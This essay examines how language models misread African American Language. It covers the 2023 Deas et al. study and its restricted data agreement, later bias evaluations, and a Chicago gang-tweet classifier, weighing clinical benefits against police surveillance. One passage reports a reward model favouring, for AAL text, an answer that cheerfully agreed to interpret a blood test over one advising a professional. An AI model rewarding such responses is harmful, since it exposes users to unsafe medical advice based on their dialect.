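# Making language models better at understanding African American Language: surveillance risks, benefits in clinical notes, and restricted data release

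## African American Language and what it means for a model to understand it

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Many but not all African Americans speak it, as do some other people. Language models and speech-recognition software handle it less accurately than White Mainstream English (WME), the variety that American schools teach as standard. If developers close that gap, a nurse's software can record a patient's account of pain as the patient meant it, but a police analyst's software can also extract more information from the same person's tweets and phone calls. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) raised both possibilities in the ethics statement of *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*.

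### The grammar, and how a misreading happens

Linguists describe AAL as rule-governed, meaning that its patterns allow some sentences and rule out others. The examples below come from ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a web page that matches features to recordings of speakers; APiCS's *Survey chapter*, which the linguist Lisa Green wrote for an atlas of pidgin and creole languages; and Rickford and King's *Language and Linguistics on Trial* (2016), a study of AAL speakers in court.

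| Feature | Example | Meaning in WME |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | They be bothering you | They bother you regularly |
| Dropped "is" | He nice | He is nice |
| Remote past "been" (stressed, so linguists write BIN) | She BIN married | She has been married for a long time and still is |
| Existential "it" | It's a fly on my back | There's a fly on my back |
| Negative concord | I ain't never had no money | I have never had any money |

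The rules of AAL are easiest to see in the sentences they rule out. Speakers drop "is" and "are" but never "am", so "he nice" is grammatical and "I coming over" isn't. Habitual "be" marks something that recurs, and Green shows how strict this requirement is. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical because it describes a pattern across many churches, but the same sentence about a single pool isn't, because one pool's location doesn't recur.

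Some of these features also occur in other dialects. Double negatives (negative concord) work the same way in other vernacular dialects, and white Southerners also drop "are", though ORAAL describes dropping "is" as unique to AAL. Software that treated double negatives as a sign of AAL would flag many people who don't speak it.

The features most likely to mislead are probably the ones that look like WME but mean something else. In "She BIN married", the stress on "BIN" means that she married long ago and is still married. Someone who hears "she has been married" may well conclude that the marriage ended. Rickford and King describe a 1975 test in which 25 Black and 25 white respondents answered four questions about such sentences. Twenty-three Black respondents and eight white respondents got the first question right, while 15 Black respondents and one white respondent got all four right.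 Ten white respondents got every question wrong. These people were listening to their own language, and the task is harder for software that works from text, because an ordinary transcript has only "been" and doesn't mark the stress.

On the patterns Green describes, a patient who says "my chest hurting" is reporting pain now, "my chest be hurting" reports pain that comes and goes, and "my chest BIN hurting" reports pain that began long ago and hasn't stopped for good. (None of these examples comes from a real patient.) A note that put "chest is hurting" for all three would lose the timing of the pain, which is what a doctor most needs to ask about. Lawyers face the same problem. *Black English for Lawyers*, a law-review primer, opens with the difference between "she running" and "she be running".

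### What to call it

Over fifty years, scholars have called the variety Black English, Ebonics, African American English (AAE), African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and African American Language (AAL), and they haven't always meant the same speakers. In 1972, William Labov used "Black English Vernacular" mainly for the speech of Black youths aged 8 to 19 in the inner cities. John Rickford uses "AAVE" only for the nonstandard forms that people use in casual conversation, and "AAE" for the full range of English that African Americans speak, including standard varieties. Erica Britt and Tracey Weldon prefer "AAE" partly because most speakers see themselves primarily as speakers of English. ORAAL, which collects these definitions, uses "AAL" as a deliberately broad term that covers differences in age, class, region and education.

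Deas and colleagues chose the terms "African American Language" (AAL) and "White Mainstream English" (WME) because the older labels imply that AAL is "non-standard", and because "White Mainstream" identifies whose norms WME reflects. These terms also suit a discussion of software because the relevant language ranges from young people's tweets to patients' conversations with nurses, and a label for inner-city teenagers would misdescribe much of it. However, Deas and colleagues used "African American Vernacular English" and "Standard American English" in their instructions to OpenAI's GPT models because the models assigned those phrases a higher probability, and earlier work had found that higher-probability prompts tend to get better results.

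Because "AAL" is a broad name, two studies of it may have measured quite different speech. The size of a gap in one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Race and dialect

Race doesn't reliably indicate who speaks AAL. Green notes that some African Americans grow up with it as a native variety, while others use it as a second variety or only in certain close networks. Researchers still use race as a proxy for speaking AAL, presumably because race is easier to record.

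The data that Deas and colleagues gathered show that choosing text by people's race can be an unreliable way to find AAL. One of their six sources was a set of Reddit threads open only to users who had sent in a photograph of a forearm to show their skin tone. The photograph could help show that a user was a person of colour, but not how they wrote. Another source was ten focus groups on grief in Harlem's African American community, where most participants were college-educated professionals and AAL features were sparse. GPT-4's shortfall on AAL was largest on a collection of tweets where AAL features were frequent, and among the smallest on the focus groups. A researcher who had only the focus groups might have concluded that GPT-4 had little trouble with AAL.

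AAL speakers don't always use its distinctive grammar. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, drew 100 five-turn excerpts from CORAAL, a public collection of interviews with AAL speakers. They used only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, since people often shift towards standard forms with a stranger. A linguist still found none of five common AAL features in 37 of the excerpts.

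A single speaker's use of AAL also varies with the setting. Rickford and King found that Rachel Jeantel, a prosecution witness in the 2013 trial over the killing of Trayvon Martin, left off the plural "-s" 27% of the time across her recorded speech but only 11% in a television interview. Patients may shift in the same way in front of an unfamiliar doctor. If so, a test on relaxed conversation would overstate how much AAL a clinic's software has to process, while a test on clinic recordings would understate how badly the software handles patients' speech outside the clinic.

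A different worry for policing is that software that detects AAL features also works as a rough detector of race, even if nobody enters race as a variable. Because race and dialect are only loosely linked, it will miss some Black people and wrongly flag some people who aren't Black.

### Five abilities that people call "understanding"

A system can detect AAL, transcribe it, interpret it, produce it, or judge the person who uses it. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

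Detection means deciding whether a passage contains AAL features. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really contain the feature. Recall is the share of passages containing the feature that the system flags. De Timmerman and colleagues measured both on their 100 stretches of talk, using small commercial models from 2025. With hand-finished instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.99, averaged over five features, when it reasoned step by step before answering. With reasoning switched off, recall was still 0.95 but precision fell to 0.49, so that for a typical feature about half the flags were wrong. A monitoring system with those figures would miss very little AAL and would attribute a lot of it to people who hadn't used it. (The answer key came from one linguist, and no AAL speaker was available to check it.)

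Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software transcribes speech into text. Its accuracy is usually measured by word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "they done got it" and the transcript has "they got it", one of the four words was deleted, so the WER is 25%. Rickford and King found this error in a police transcript of a jail call. The same transcript had "I'm fit to be admitted" where the suspect had said "I'm fitna be admitted", meaning he was about to be admitted.

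Word error rate (WER) treats all words alike, so it can miss a serious loss of meaning. If "She BIN married" is transcribed as "she been married", the WER is zero. WER is still the main measure in the field, and Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 44 papers in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, describe higher error rates for AAL speakers as a regular finding. They also list surveillance and policing among the settings where misrecognition does harm. Poor recognition doesn't necessarily protect AAL speakers from monitoring, because police can still record them and act on a mistaken transcript.

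Once the words are on the page, "comprehension" should mean interpretation, which is recovering what the speaker or writer meant. Deas and colleagues define a model's understanding this way, as accurately encoding a text's meaning and features, and set aside questions of cognition. They had models rewrite African American Language (AAL) in White Mainstream English (WME). The models they tested in 2023 handled "ain't", double negation and habitual "be", but all of them failed on existential "it". GPT-4, for example, turned "It used to be broken controllers" (there used to be broken controllers) into a statement that controllers used to break. Flan-T5, a smaller model from Google, left "he faded" unchanged, although the speaker meant that the man was high, which both a nurse and a drug investigator would want to know.

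Production means writing or speaking AAL, and it gives the clearest evidence that a model can be good at one ability and poor at another. De Timmerman and colleagues gave each model five turns of a conversation and a one-line summary of what the next turn should convey, without mentioning dialect. At least one AAL feature appeared in 14% of the human speakers' actual turns, but in only 5.0% of those written by Gemini with reasoning, the best detector in the study. The figures for the other two set-ups were 7.1% and 7.5%. The human figure is based on only 100 turns, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

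Models can misrepresent AAL and its speakers even when asked outright to write it. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models for AAL and compared the output with human speech and tweets. Meta's Llama 3 used habitual "be" only 14% as often as people do. When asked to invent life stories for African American speakers, the models repeatedly wrote about absent fathers, gangs and poverty.

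A model may understand a message perfectly and still rate the speaker as angrier or less able because of the dialect, which is dialect prejudice. Researchers isolate this prejudice by holding the message's content constant. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used 15 pairs of short biographical introductions and 20 pairs of messages expressing confrontation or frustration. Each pair had the same content in AAL and in WME, and the models rated the messages for toxicity and anger without any label of race or dialect. Since only the grammar and a few dialect words differed within a pair, any systematic difference in ratings must come from them. The design's weakness is that the AAL versions were made by applying a list of nine features to WME originals. Text made by rule can differ from what AAL speakers write, and De Timmerman and colleagues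 cite evidence that models have more difficulty with human-written AAL.

### Where the nurse and the analyst overlap

Software for nurses and software for police analysts both need to transcribe and interpret AAL. The analyst's software also benefits from detecting AAL when the job is to pick a few posts or calls out of a very large number. Neither job requires the software to produce AAL. Deas and colleagues say they aren't trying to build a model that does, and withholding that ability would do patients little harm. Biased judgement is harmful in both settings, since it could make a patient seem less believable and a frustrated message seem more like a threat. Removing that bias does not require helping anyone better understand what AAL speakers mean.

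The conflict is almost entirely over transcription and interpretation, because the nurse and the analyst both rely on these abilities. Developers can't provide them for the nurse without also making them available to the analyst. Police interest in these abilities predates language models. In 2010 the US Drug Enforcement Administration advertised for nine "Ebonics" translators to help with wiretapped conversations. Rickford and King point out that AAL-speaking witnesses and defendants had no such help in court at the time.

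Researchers call a dataset or capability dual use when it serves both helpful and harmful purposes. One response is restricted release, in which the holder gives data only to approved people or for approved purposes, under a licence or signed agreement. Deas and colleagues restricted their data with a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which requires each recipient to state an intended use and accept limits on it. But some of their texts came from CORAAL, which is public, so the agreement does not restrict access to the original interviews.

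## The 2023 study that measured the gap and restricted its data

Deas and colleagues wanted to know how much meaning language models lose when they read AAL. Their team included computer scientists, a linguist and social-work researchers.

### Collecting 346 pairs

To compare the two varieties fairly, the team needed the same content in both. They took real AAL texts and had AAL speakers rewrite each one in WME. This produced 346 pairs from six sources:

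- tweets from TwitterAAE, an existing research collection (58 pairs)
- interviews from CORAAL (56)
- posts from the Reddit threads open only to users of colour (61)
- comments from the same threads (60)
- lyrics from 27 hip-hop songs (57)
- transcripts of ten focus groups on grief in Harlem (54)

The texts average about 16 words, so the AAL texts total only 5,632 words. The sampling also favoured texts with AAL features. This makes the dataset useful for finding errors, but a gap measured on it is probably larger than the one an average AAL speaker would encounter.

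The researchers held the focus groups between February and November 2022, partly to learn how police brutality affects grief. Participants talked about the deaths of loved ones, COVID-19 and police shootings. So a dataset that might help police read AAL includes people's reactions to police shootings. The transcripts most needed protection because, unlike the tweets and lyrics, they presumably weren't already public.

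Four AAL speakers aged 20 to 28 wrote the WME versions: two linguistics students, a computer science student and a social work researcher. Their instructions were to keep the meaning, tone and profanity and to avoid unnecessary changes. To check consistency, the authors had them rewrite some of the same texts and calculated

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the number of edits it takes to turn one person's rewrite into another's, and $D_e$ is the number it takes when the rewrites come from randomly matched texts. They got 0.80, so two rewrites of the same text differed about a fifth as much as two unrelated ones. This is less impressive than it sounds. Two people rewriting one sentence will share most of its words anyway, even if they disagree about the one phrase that is hard to interpret.

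### Two tests of six models

In the first test, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Flan-T5 rewrote the AAL texts in WME and the WME texts in AAL. The rewrites were first scored by how many words they shared with the human version. GPT-3 scored 69.5 out of 100 when writing WME and 56.5 when writing AAL, and the other models also did better in WME. But an unchanged copy of the input would have scored 77.4, higher than any of the three GPT models, so this score is a weak measure of understanding.

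The human ratings are more useful. Annotators scored rewrites of 100 texts from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the rewrite reflected the original meaning accurately and 5 meant it did so completely accurately. Nobody rated a text they had rewritten themselves.

| Who rewrote the text | Meaning kept, AAL to WME | Meaning kept, WME to AAL |
|---|---|---|
| Human (for WME to AAL, the original AAL text) | 4.53 | 4.51 |
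| Flan-T5, after extra training on 72 pairs | 4.45 | 4.79 |
| GPT-4 | 3.96 | 4.67 |
| ChatGPT | 3.80 | 3.99 |
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 4.18 |

Every model lost more meaning when rewriting text from AAL than when rewriting text into it. GPT-4 preserved meaning about as well as people did when writing AAL, but scored more than half a point lower than they did when interpreting it. Deas and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have trouble understanding AAL. I think the direction of the gap supports them, though a score of 3.96 also means that GPT-4's typical rewrite was roughly accurate.

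Flan-T5's high score is misleading because the model often changed very little, and raters who speak AAL can understand an AAL phrase left in place. The ratings are also noisy. Flan-T5 left "It used to be broken controllers" unchanged and got 1.5 for meaning, while GPT-3 wrote "It used to be malfunctioning controllers", which also keeps the AAL "It used to be", and got 4.5.

The gap may also arise because the models were censoring the texts rather than misreading them. GPT-4 removed 84% of offensive words when it turned AAL into WME, and a rewrite can lose some of its meaning along with the swearing. The study checked this by separating texts that had an offensive word from those that didn't. In texts with an offensive word, GPT-4's score for meaning was 1.29 points lower from AAL to WME than in the other direction. In texts without one, it was still 0.56 points lower. Censorship probably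 accounts for some of the loss, but not all of it.

The second test, masked span prediction, hides a phrase and measures how much probability a model gives to the original words. The researchers ran it on GPT-3, T5 and BART because OpenAI didn't provide the necessary probabilities for its chat models. They reported perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the original phrase a lower probability. For hidden verb phrases, GPT-3's perplexity was 12.2 in AAL and 8.8 in WME, and BART's was 3,901 and 3,015. Verbs are where AAL marks whether something is habitual, finished or long-standing. For phrases hidden at random, GPT-3 did slightly better on AAL (8.0 against 8.8). This test is weaker evidence about comprehension than the ratings are, because a model can give a phrase a low probability and still understand it.

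### Two misreadings

Flan-T5 left "he faded" (he's high) unchanged, though it replaced the swear word just before it with "Hey" and corrected the spelling elsewhere in the text. The result looks like a finished rewrite, so a reader who doesn't know the slang has no warning that the model didn't interpret the one phrase that needed it.

The other text begins "been wilding since a juvi". The annotators wrote "I was wild since I was a juvenile", and ChatGPT wrote "I have been behaving recklessly since my time in juvenile detention". Deas and colleagues present this as a failure on the remote past "been", which the model read as an ordinary "have been". It isn't their strongest example, because "since" already marks when the behaviour began and the annotators' version doesn't make clear that it continues.

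The reference to detention seems like the more serious error. "Juvie" often means juvenile detention, so ChatGPT's guess is understandable, but the annotators understood the speaker to be saying only that they were young. A police analyst who relied on the rewrite would see an admission of a criminal past that the speaker never made. GPT-4 made a related mistake elsewhere in the data, when it interpreted a speaker's phrase for themselves as referring to someone else. In cases like these, better comprehension would protect the speaker from the police as well as help the people doing the monitoring.

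### What the agreement asks for

The ethics statement begins with harm, giving police analysis of social media as its example. Its examples of benefit come from mental health and medicine, and include patient notes that "fully present the pain" of African American patients in the emergency room. For the patient notes, it cites a 2015 set of nursing recommendations on assessing pain in older African Americans, which supports the medical need but not any claim about language models.

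Their compromise was the MOU, which another project had already tried with tweets from Chicago. It has four terms, and each leaves an important question unanswered.

The statement limits the data to research purposes, which rules out putting it straight into a commercial product. It's less clear whether this also rules out use by a police department's own research unit, or by a university laboratory that a police department pays. The statement also doesn't cover models trained on the data. If a researcher publishes such a model, anyone can use it without signing anything.

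The term **"improved interpretation of AAL in the context of an application for social good"** excludes projects that aim to generate AAL. But it permits work on interpretation, which a police analyst would want, so nearly all of the protection depends on the words "social good". Police could argue in good faith that reading posts to prevent a shooting is a social good. Many of the people who wrote those posts would disagree, and the term leaves open whose view counts.

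A stated intended use at least creates a record that someone could hold a recipient to. The data release statement doesn't specify whether recipients must report back, ask again if their plans change, or delete the data when they finish.

**An ethics agreement.** The statement says that applicants must sign one and doesn't say what it contains.

It also doesn't name anyone to approve applications, check on recipients or act if somebody breaks the terms. Those tasks would presumably fall to the researchers or their universities. Without an enforcer, the MOU mainly deters people who would rather not lie on a form. That makes careless use of the data less likely, but it would do little to stop someone determined to break the terms.

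The data has at least one documented use. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used all 346 pairs, plus 2,019 from another collection, to test whether reward models are biased against AAL. (A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots.) Nicholas Deas co-wrote the paper, so we can't infer much from it about how the agreement would apply to outside researchers. The MOU's wording is also awkward here, because testing for bias is clearly in the spirit of the agreement but it's a stretch to call it "improved interpretation".

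### Why models still see so little AAL

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now outdated, but one likely cause of their errors, the scarcity of AAL in training data, has persisted. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of language model training text. AAL made up as little as 0.007% of documents in the collections meant for general training, and no more than 0.18% in any of them. Developers of leading commercial models keep their training data secret, so these figures are only suggestive for those models.

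The searches relied on a classifier that researchers had built from tweets, which made many mistakes. Three AAL speakers read 1,054 texts that it had flagged in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and found identifiable AAL in fewer than half. Among the texts the classifier was most confident about, only 23% contained identifiable AAL, because many were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share of AAL could therefore be lower than the published figures, although the classifier must also have missed some AAL.

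Much of the AAL in the filtered version of C4 isn't ordinary speech. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating AAL on social media. About 12% of the documents that the classifier had labelled as AAL overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A model that learns AAL from this material will have been trained on plenty of boasting and advertising but very little of how patients describe their symptoms to nurses.

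Filtering makes the shortage worse. Developers use automatic filters to remove text that is toxic, badly written or not in English. Deas, Vente and colleagues ran 16 of them on web documents and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAL than WME. In their counts, applying C4's list of banned words removes about 8% of all documents and about 37% of those labelled as AAL.

The obvious remedy is to train models on more everyday AAL, and the 2023 study recommends that developers of medical and legal models keep it in their training data. But the study also warns that adding AAL without the consent and involvement of its speakers could expose people's private information and spread misleading versions of the language. These risks are hard to avoid because transcripts of natural conversation are scarce online, so someone would have to record people talking. The recordings most useful for training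 a model on ordinary AAL are also the ones speakers have most reason to keep private.

### How newer models do

Most later studies ask models the same question in both varieties and compare the answers, rather than asking them to explain what an AAL speaker meant. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, did this with 2,850 exam-style questions and seven models. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was lower on the AAL versions, falling from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science and from 82.1% to 74.5% on science and mathematics. A language model had written those versions using a list of 11 grammatical features. When the researchers converted them back, 93.7% matched the original meaning, so some of the drop may come from questions whose meaning changed in translation.

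*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) uses better material and a newer model. Its questions came from ReDial, a set of problems in algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning that AAL speakers had rewritten by hand. When GPT-5.5 reasoned step by step, it got 91.1% right in WME and 88.0% in AAL, which means about a third more wrong answers in AAL. All eight models did worse in AAL, by 1.5 to 5.7 points with step-by-step reasoning, and the gap didn't shrink consistently as models got larger. These figures can't be compared with GPT-4 Turbo's to measure progress because the questions were different.

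Yang found evidence that the gap isn't due to unfamiliar spelling. In smaller open models, AAL reduced accuracy by 3.09 points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages reduced it by at most 1.23. AAL also remained harder to predict, as it was in 2023. Across nine open models, perplexity was roughly 75% higher on the AAL versions of the questions.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models and found a different kind of failure. After the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". A model can do this and still understand the speaker perfectly. The paper's sentiment test comes closer to measuring comprehension. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated tweets from AAL into WME and back, and each model then labeled each version positive, negative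 or neutral. The test included only cases where the original and the back-translation got the same label, and where AAL speakers had judged the back-translation natural. The WME version still got a different label in 13% to 48% of these cases, depending on the model.

The top of that range probably overstates the effect of dialect. The two worst models, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, often changed their answers between two AAL versions of the same tweet. If their answers were partly random, they would also differ between the AAL and WME versions even if dialect had no effect. The range for the four more consistent models was 13% to 21%, but even for them, a changed label could mean that the model either misread the tweet or judged the dialect.

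Adjusting a model's internal activity while it was running reduced the problem without retraining. The adjustment added the average difference between the model's activity on AAL and on WME, which raised the share of tweets that got the same label in both varieties by 4 to 14 percentage points. The calculation used 7,000 pairs, about twenty times as many as Deas and colleagues had in total.

Results for reward models depend heavily on who wrote the AAL. When Mire and colleagues used software to convert a standard benchmark into AAL, 17 reward models became 4 percentage points less accurate on average at predicting which answer people preferred. For example, given a request for help interpreting a blood test, one model scored the answer that advised seeing a professional higher in WME, but in AAL it scored one that cheerfully agreed to read the results higher. All 17 models also gave lower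 scores to the converted AAL text.

On the human-written pairs, including the 346 from 2023, that pattern disappeared. Nine models significantly favoured the AAL version and six the WME version. The test was somewhat artificial because the models scored the texts without an accompanying question. But Yang also found no consistent penalty in ten reward models on the hand-written ReDial problems, where the preferred variety changed with the topic. So part of the apparent bias may be a reaction to clumsy machine-made AAL. This is a good argument for collecting authentic text and the best evidence that the restricted pairs are worth having.

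People who want paired AAL text no longer depend on that dataset. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* comes with a release of 17,479 tweets with their translations, about fifty times as many items as the MOU covers. Its ethics section discusses consent and the risk that someone might reverse the technique to increase bias, but not policing. Mire and colleagues do raise surveillance as a risk of better comprehension. The machine translations in the larger release are less trustworthy than rewrites by AAL speakers, though three speakers checked 2,000 of them and gave the same verdict as one another on whether the meaning had survived in 91.3% of cases. (That is a measure of agreement, so it doesn't say how often Gemini was right.)

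None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. Even De Timmerman and colleagues, who published in November, used smaller models from 2025. It would be surprising if the newest models still misunderstood "he faded", since slang is easy to learn from examples. They may have more trouble with the stressed "BIN", because ordinary spelling doesn't show the stress.

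## Tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago

The MOU that Deas and colleagues used in 2023 had a precedent in a Columbia University project on tweets by young people in Chicago gangs. Computer scientists and social work researchers there trained software to find posts expressing grief or aggression. They wanted to help violence outreach workers, who try to calm disputes before anyone starts shooting and were already searching social media by hand.

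Patton, Frey and colleagues (2020) described the project's method and their doubts about it in *Contextual Analysis of Social Media*. They analysed 5,808 tweets by Gakirah Barnes, a gang member who died in a shooting in 2014 aged 17, and by the people she communicated with most on Twitter.

Knowing AAL isn't enough to understand these tweets. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the project, includes a post about smoking a named person. The name belonged to a dead member of a rival gang, and the annotators labelled the post aggressive, though it looks like a post about drugs. In another post, "thirsty" meant that the poster's friend was ready to kill someone. The word is harmless in plenty of other tweets, including some from Chicago.

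### How the researchers labelled the tweets

Social work researchers sorted the tweets into three categories. "Loss" covered distress, sadness, loneliness and death. "Aggression" covered insults, threats, bragging, hypervigilance (being constantly on guard) and challenges to authority. "Other" covered everything else, from friendships to drugs. Most tweets weren't about violence. Of the 4,936 labelled tweets that Chang and colleagues used, 329 were aggression, 734 were loss and 3,873 were other.

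The annotators considered each tweet's context as well as its words, because aggressive posts often refer to earlier events in coded language. Young people from the area explained slang and names. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes hiring formerly gang-involved young people as community experts for this work. Two annotators separately labelled each of 3,000 tweets. When they disagreed, the social work researchers decided the label with young people who lived in or next to Barnes's neighbourhood.

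The project treated agreement between annotators as a safeguard against misreading. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tweets on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement because two people who called nearly every tweet "other" would agree most of the time without reading carefully. Kappa was 0.94 for aggression and 0.83 for loss, which is very high for a task like this. However, annotators with the same training can make the same mistakes, and nobody could ask most of the people who wrote the tweets what they had meant.

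### What better labels changed

For the 2020 experiment, the researchers trained a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, on two sets of labels, one from the contextual reading and the other from keywords in the tweets. They compared the results by macro F1. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score, $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is the average over the three categories, so the rare aggressive tweets count as much as the common "other" ones. The classifier scored 64.26 out of 100 with the contextual labels and 52.00 with the keyword labels.

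The researchers presumably scored both classifiers against contextual labels, which would favour the one trained on them. Even so, a 12-point difference is large, and it's easier to judge from the figures for aggression alone. The classifier trained on contextual labels had 50% precision and 27.6% recall, compared with 19.7% and 24.1% for the one trained on keyword labels.

Suppose there are 100 aggressive tweets to find. The keyword system catches about 24 of them. Since only 19.7% of its flags are right, it raises about 122 flags, 98 of them false. The contextual system catches about 28 and raises 28 false flags. The last row of the table gives the same calculation for the best model in Chang and colleagues' paper, a neural network that also used the tweet author's recent posts and contacts. The paper used fewer tweets and a different test, so the comparison with the other two rows is rough.

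| System | Aggressive tweets caught | Aggressive tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword labels, 2020 | 24 | 76 | 98 |
| Contextual labels, 2020 | 28 | 72 | 28 |
| Neural network with context, Chang and colleagues | 46 | 54 | 75 |

Contextual labels helped almost entirely by reducing false flags. The gain in tweets caught may be noise. The four percentages fit a test with 58 aggressive tweets, in which the system with contextual labels flagged 32 tweets and caught 16 of the aggressive ones, while the other flagged 71 and caught 14. If these counts are right, the difference in recall is two tweets.

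### When fewer false flags help the young people

A system that misses 72 of 100 aggressive tweets can't replace reading the posts, though it might help an outreach worker decide which to read first. A false flag leads to an unnecessary conversation, but missing a tweet could mean a death that somebody might have prevented. An outreach worker might therefore reasonably prefer the 2018 network, which catches far more aggressive tweets but also raises more false flags.

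False flags matter much more to the young people when police read them. If a department was going to scan these tweets anyway, replacing the keyword system with the contextual one would spare about 70 innocent posts from suspicion for every 100 aggressive ones. But this assumes the department would scan the same number of tweets with either system, which seems unlikely. Officers would probably learn to ignore a tool that is wrong four times out of five, but they might well act on one that is wrong only half the time. If the department ran the contextual system on four times as many tweets, it would raise more false flags in total than with the keyword system.

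Correct flags can also do harm. The "aggression" label includes bragging and challenges to authority, so it correctly applies to a teenager's insult to the police. An outreach worker who knows the teenager can tell the insult from a threat, but a list of flagged accounts doesn't show the difference. Earlier research by the project also found that expressions of loss tended to precede aggressive posts, within about two days. If someone's friend had just died, an outreach worker could use a "loss" flag to offer them support, but a police analyst could use the same flag to put them under surveillance.

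Patton, Frey and colleagues argue that a more accurate system may do more harm, for reasons like these. Chang and colleagues had already listed the main risks as misidentified tweets, more police involvement and loss of privacy. Better accuracy reduces only misidentification, and could easily make the other two worse by making the posts more useful to police. The counterargument is that police read these posts whether or not researchers build anything, and often read them poorly. So whether accuracy helps depends mostly on who gets the system and what they would have used otherwise.

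### The data that made the difference

One result from 2018 is important for any decision about releasing AAL data, because it suggests that general AAL text was of little use for this task. The neural network began with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word according to the words that tend to appear near it. Chang and colleagues tried embeddings learned from different collections of text:

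| Source of the embeddings | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| About 1.1 million AAL tweets from an existing research collection | 61.2 |
| About 800,000 tweets from the part of Chicago's South Side where the gangs were based | 62.5 |
| None (random starting values) | 62.9 |
| About 1 million tweets from the young people's own network | 67.2 |

Only text from the network itself helped; neither the AAL tweets nor the South Side tweets did better than random numbers. On this evidence, a police department that wanted to monitor a particular group would gain little from a general AAL dataset and a lot from collecting the group's own public posts. However, the result is from 2018, and today's language models learn from text in a very different way. They probably need much less local material to pick up slang, but they would still need local posts to know about recent deaths.

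The best network used context from up to 90 days of an author's earlier tweets, weighted towards recent ones, and a summary of the author's exchanges with each person mentioned. This context raised its F1 for aggression from 38.2 to 42.0. Understanding posts like these better partly depends on knowing more about the author and the author's friends, so it's hard to improve accuracy without some loss of privacy.

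### What the project did to limit misuse

The researchers encrypted their collection and removed names from the tweets they published. They also reworded quoted tweets so that the originals couldn't be found with a search engine. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), a paper on tweets with images that was also meant to help outreach workers, went further and illustrated its method with invented tweets. This seems better when an invented example will do, because friends of the person who posted a real tweet might recognise it even after rewording.

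Under the project's ethics guidelines, violence prevention organisations advise on whether and when to involve the police. This is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it leaves the decision to people who have to keep the community's trust. But it binds only the project and its partners.

Other researchers could get the tweets' ID numbers if they signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) that stated their intended use and accepted the ethics guidelines. An ID lets the recipient look up a tweet only while it's still online, so a person who deletes a tweet also keeps it from later recipients. A file of full texts wouldn't offer that protection.

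The MOU covered the data but not the method. Chang and colleagues published their code openly, and their paper names Barnes and explains how they found the rest of the network, starting from her 14 most frequent contacts and adding some of her followers. A police department could have followed the same steps without the dataset. It would not have had the labels, which took months of skilled reading with local help, so in practice the MOU protected only the labels. The young people who wrote the tweets might also have wanted to know that DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly funded the work, though this doesn't show that anyone in the military used it.

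### How police have used young people's posts

The researchers' worry about police had a basis in recent events. In 2014, New York police arrested 103 alleged gang members in Harlem after watching their social media for four years. Facebook posts and videos featured prominently in the indictment, according to DNAinfo's *Vance Cast Too Wide Net Harlem Gang Crackdown Families Say* (2014). Of the 100 people charged when the article was published, 25 were under 18 and the youngest was 15. The case concerned serious violence, including the fatal shooting of Tayshana Murphy, a young basketball star. But many of the young men were charged with conspiracy for things they had done as minors. Many of those charged had simply grown up together, which makes it hard to tell whether they were conspirators or just friends.

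*When a Facebook Like Lands You in Jail* (Robinson, 2018) recounts how prosecutors used Jelani Henry's social media activity against him. Police arrested him in 2012 on two counts of attempted murder. He matched a description of a "tall light-skinned black male", but witnesses contradicted one another and one failed to pick him out of a line-up. Prosecutors called him a known member of a violent gang because he had liked posts about a local crew and appeared in photographs with some of its members. The court denied him bail, and he was held on Rikers Island for 19 months, nine of them in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped the case.

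Henry had no criminal record. He said he liked the posts to avoid trouble with his peers, just as he avoided walking alone at night. His brother Asheem had once belonged to a neighbourhood crew, but The Nation's *How Social-Media Surveillance of Teenagers Led to a New Kind of Policing* reports that by 2011 he had distanced himself from it and started college.

On Robinson's account, the mistake in this case was to treat likes and photographs as proof of gang membership, and nobody misread any AAL. A model that understood AAL perfectly would therefore have made no difference. Counting contacts between accounts, as the 2018 network did, might have made the case against him look stronger.

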